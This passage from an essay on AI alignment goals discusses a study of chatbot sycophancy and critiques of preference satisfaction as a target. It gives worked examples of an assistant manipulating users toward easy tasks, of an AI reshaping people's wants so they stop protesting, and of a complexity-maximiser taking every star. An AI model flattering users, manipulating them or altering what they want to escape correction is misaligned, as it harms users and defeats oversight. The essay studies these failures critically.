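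The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The percentages show how the sycophantic version changed their answers compared with the critical one:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
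|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying its supposed source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were keener to use the system again. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed the effects in the table.

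The live chat had the smallest effects but gives the most convincing evidence, because the participants were talking about people they knew. It still measured only what they intended to do, and some may have apologised anyway. Cheng and colleagues worry that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy while it keeps users coming back.

Someone who favours preference satisfaction can fairly reply that approval isn't the same thing. A woman who wants to keep her friend doesn't get what she wants from a chatbot that makes her less likely to apologise, however highly she rates it. This reply defends preference satisfaction as an ideal, but it helps less with training an AI, because ratings are immediate and easy to collect, whereas finding out whether the friendship survived may take months.

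### Are preferences basic?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better measurement wouldn't be enough. They object to what they call the preferentist approach, which combines four claims: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

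Critics of preference satisfaction argue mainly that preferences come from values and reasons. A ranking can show that a man prefers having no bridge to having one, but not whether he wants to protect a rare fish or keep out people from across the river. We may think that only one of these reasons deserves any weight. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that cleaning up preferences, for example by leaving out choices made under addiction, requires standards from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as addiction and why it disqualifies a choice. This is a good objection to using preferences as a way to avoid value judgements altogether.

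People may also have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Suppose a student can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. An extra £100 a year as a lawyer probably wouldn't decide it for her, as it would if she found the two careers exactly equal. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because it has to give one career a higher number or give both the same number.

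Informed preferences can account for people learning new facts. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people also change what they value without becoming better or worse informed, sometimes deliberately and sometimes under pressure. It's then unclear whether an AI should serve a person's old values or their new ones. Two years later, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism that methods for training language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

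An assistant that tries to satisfy requests across many tasks may have a reason to change what people ask for. If it earns 0.6 points for a typical hard request and 0.95 for an easy one, it gains 35 points over 100 requests by persuading its user to make easy requests instead of hard ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building an assistant that has no preference between tasks, only preferences about how well it does each one.

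That may not be enough if the assistant can plan ahead. Suppose a task goes well 90% of the time, and the user switches to another task half the time whatever happens. The results are 45% good work, 5% bad work and 50% switching. An assistant could instead make the user switch every time the work is going badly and 44.4% of the time when it's going well, which gives 50% good work, no bad work and 50% switching. The assistant has then manipulated the user without making a switch more likely overall, so it didn't need to prefer one task to another. Researchers still disagree about whether a better decision rule could prevent this.

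The paper's main alternative is to give each AI system standards that suit its role, agreed by the people it affects. A good assistant respects its user's values, admits when a choice has no best answer, and refuses to harm others. Addicting a user to a drug in order to supply it would violate the standards of that role, so they rule out Parfit's injections without anyone having to count desires or decide which are global.

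Preferentists have some good replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no central planner could work out and satisfy everyone's preferences, and that nobody could safely hold the power to try. That is a strong argument against building such a planner, but preference satisfaction can be the correct standard even if aiming at it directly is a bad idea. Their own account separates the procedure an AI follows from the standard for judging the results. People would also negotiate the AI's rules partly on the basis of what they want, so preferences would still have a large influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that a fair agreement needs reasons everybody could accept, and that wanting something isn't always such a reason.

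The proposal is more obviously limited as a way to judge futures because, by design, it has no universal scale of better and worse consequences. Its rules could forbid an AI from drugging or replacing people, but they couldn't establish which of two permissible futures is better.

### The measures side by side

The table compares preference satisfaction with pleasure and with the main measures of complexity and interest:

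| Measure | What it counts | Does it rank the stubbed toe correctly? | Does it register suffering? | Worst known maximum | Can the people affected correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Length of description or, for logical depth, computing time | Only by luck | No | Random noise or, for depth, endless tables of useless answers | No, their objections don't change the score |
| Compression progress | Bits an observer saves by learning | Only by luck | No | A device that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key | No, unless the observer chooses to listen |
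| Judged interest | What a person or model finds interesting | Not reliably | Only if it affects the judge's interest | A fascinating catastrophe, or a dull future with an appealing description | Yes, while they can still retrain or overrule the judge |
| Preference satisfaction | How far beings get what they want | Yes | Yes, if the sufferer wants it to stop | People altered to want what they have, or vast numbers of switch-minds | Yes, until the AI can change what they want |
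| Pleasure | Pleasure minus pain | Yes | Yes | Matter arranged into identical blissful minds | Only partly, since an objection counts only if it comes with unhappiness |

Preference satisfaction and pleasure do better than complexity and interestingness on ordinary choices, but maximizing either preference satisfaction or pleasure would be terrible. Each also handles some cases that the other gets wrong. Parfit's addictive injections satisfy a strong desire but bring no pleasure, so a hedonist has no reason to recommend them. However, a hedonist ignores the preference of someone who refuses to spend her life on a pleasure wire.

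The most important practical difference may be how an AI with each goal responds to protest. If an AI that aims to satisfy preferences misunderstands what people want, their protest is evidence of its mistake. An AI that maximises complexity could understand the same protest perfectly and have no reason to change its plans. But if the preference-satisfying AI can alter preferences and its goal allows this, it can raise its score by making people stop wanting to protest.

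### Adding a term for variety

Some people who favour preference satisfaction would add a term for complexity, partly to rule out dull futures. The combined score is P + C, where P measures satisfied preferences and C measures complexity. Like the sum of complexity and welfare, this works only while complexity scores stay small.

Let P be the average percentage of what people want that they get, so that it can't exceed 100. Suppose an AI earns 0.001 points of complexity for every star that it surrounds with varied machinery. People want it to leave one star in every hundred alone, including the Sun. If it agrees, P is 90. If it takes every star, everybody dies and P is 0. The last two columns show what happens if we cap C at 10 points:

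| Stars within reach | Spare 1% of them, no cap | Take them all, no cap | Spare 1%, capped | Take them all, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.99 | 1 | 90.99 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,080 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 9 million | 9,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 billion | 99,000,090 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

Without a cap, the AI spares people if it can reach fewer than 9 million stars. Beyond that, the last 1% of the stars adds more value through complexity than satisfying all of humanity's preferences does. Halving the weight on complexity only raises the threshold to 18 million stars.

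With the cap, complexity can never compensate for losing 90 points of preference satisfaction, however many stars the AI controls. It could still compensate for losing up to 10 points, so the designers would have to set the cap below the largest loss they were willing to accept.

The cap works here because P has a limit too. If we add up satisfied wants instead of averaging them, 10²⁰ switch-minds contribute so much to P that 10 points for variety make no difference, and the AI builds the dull galaxy that the extra term was meant to prevent. One remedy is to give copies less weight. If the first switch-mind counts fully, the second counts half, the third a quarter and so on, the whole galaxy counts for less than two switch-minds. As with welfare, the discount should apply only to the good cases, so that every victim still counts in full. The designers would also need a rule for which differences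 matter, or the AI could get full credit for every switch by giving each a different colour.

A separate term for variety may also be unnecessary, because many people already want a varied future. Their preferences give variety some weight without forcing it on people who don't want it. That weight disappears if the AI persuades or rewires people to stop caring about variety, whereas a capped term would remain. But an AI that can do this can also remove people's other wishes, and a small capped reward for variety wouldn't prevent that.
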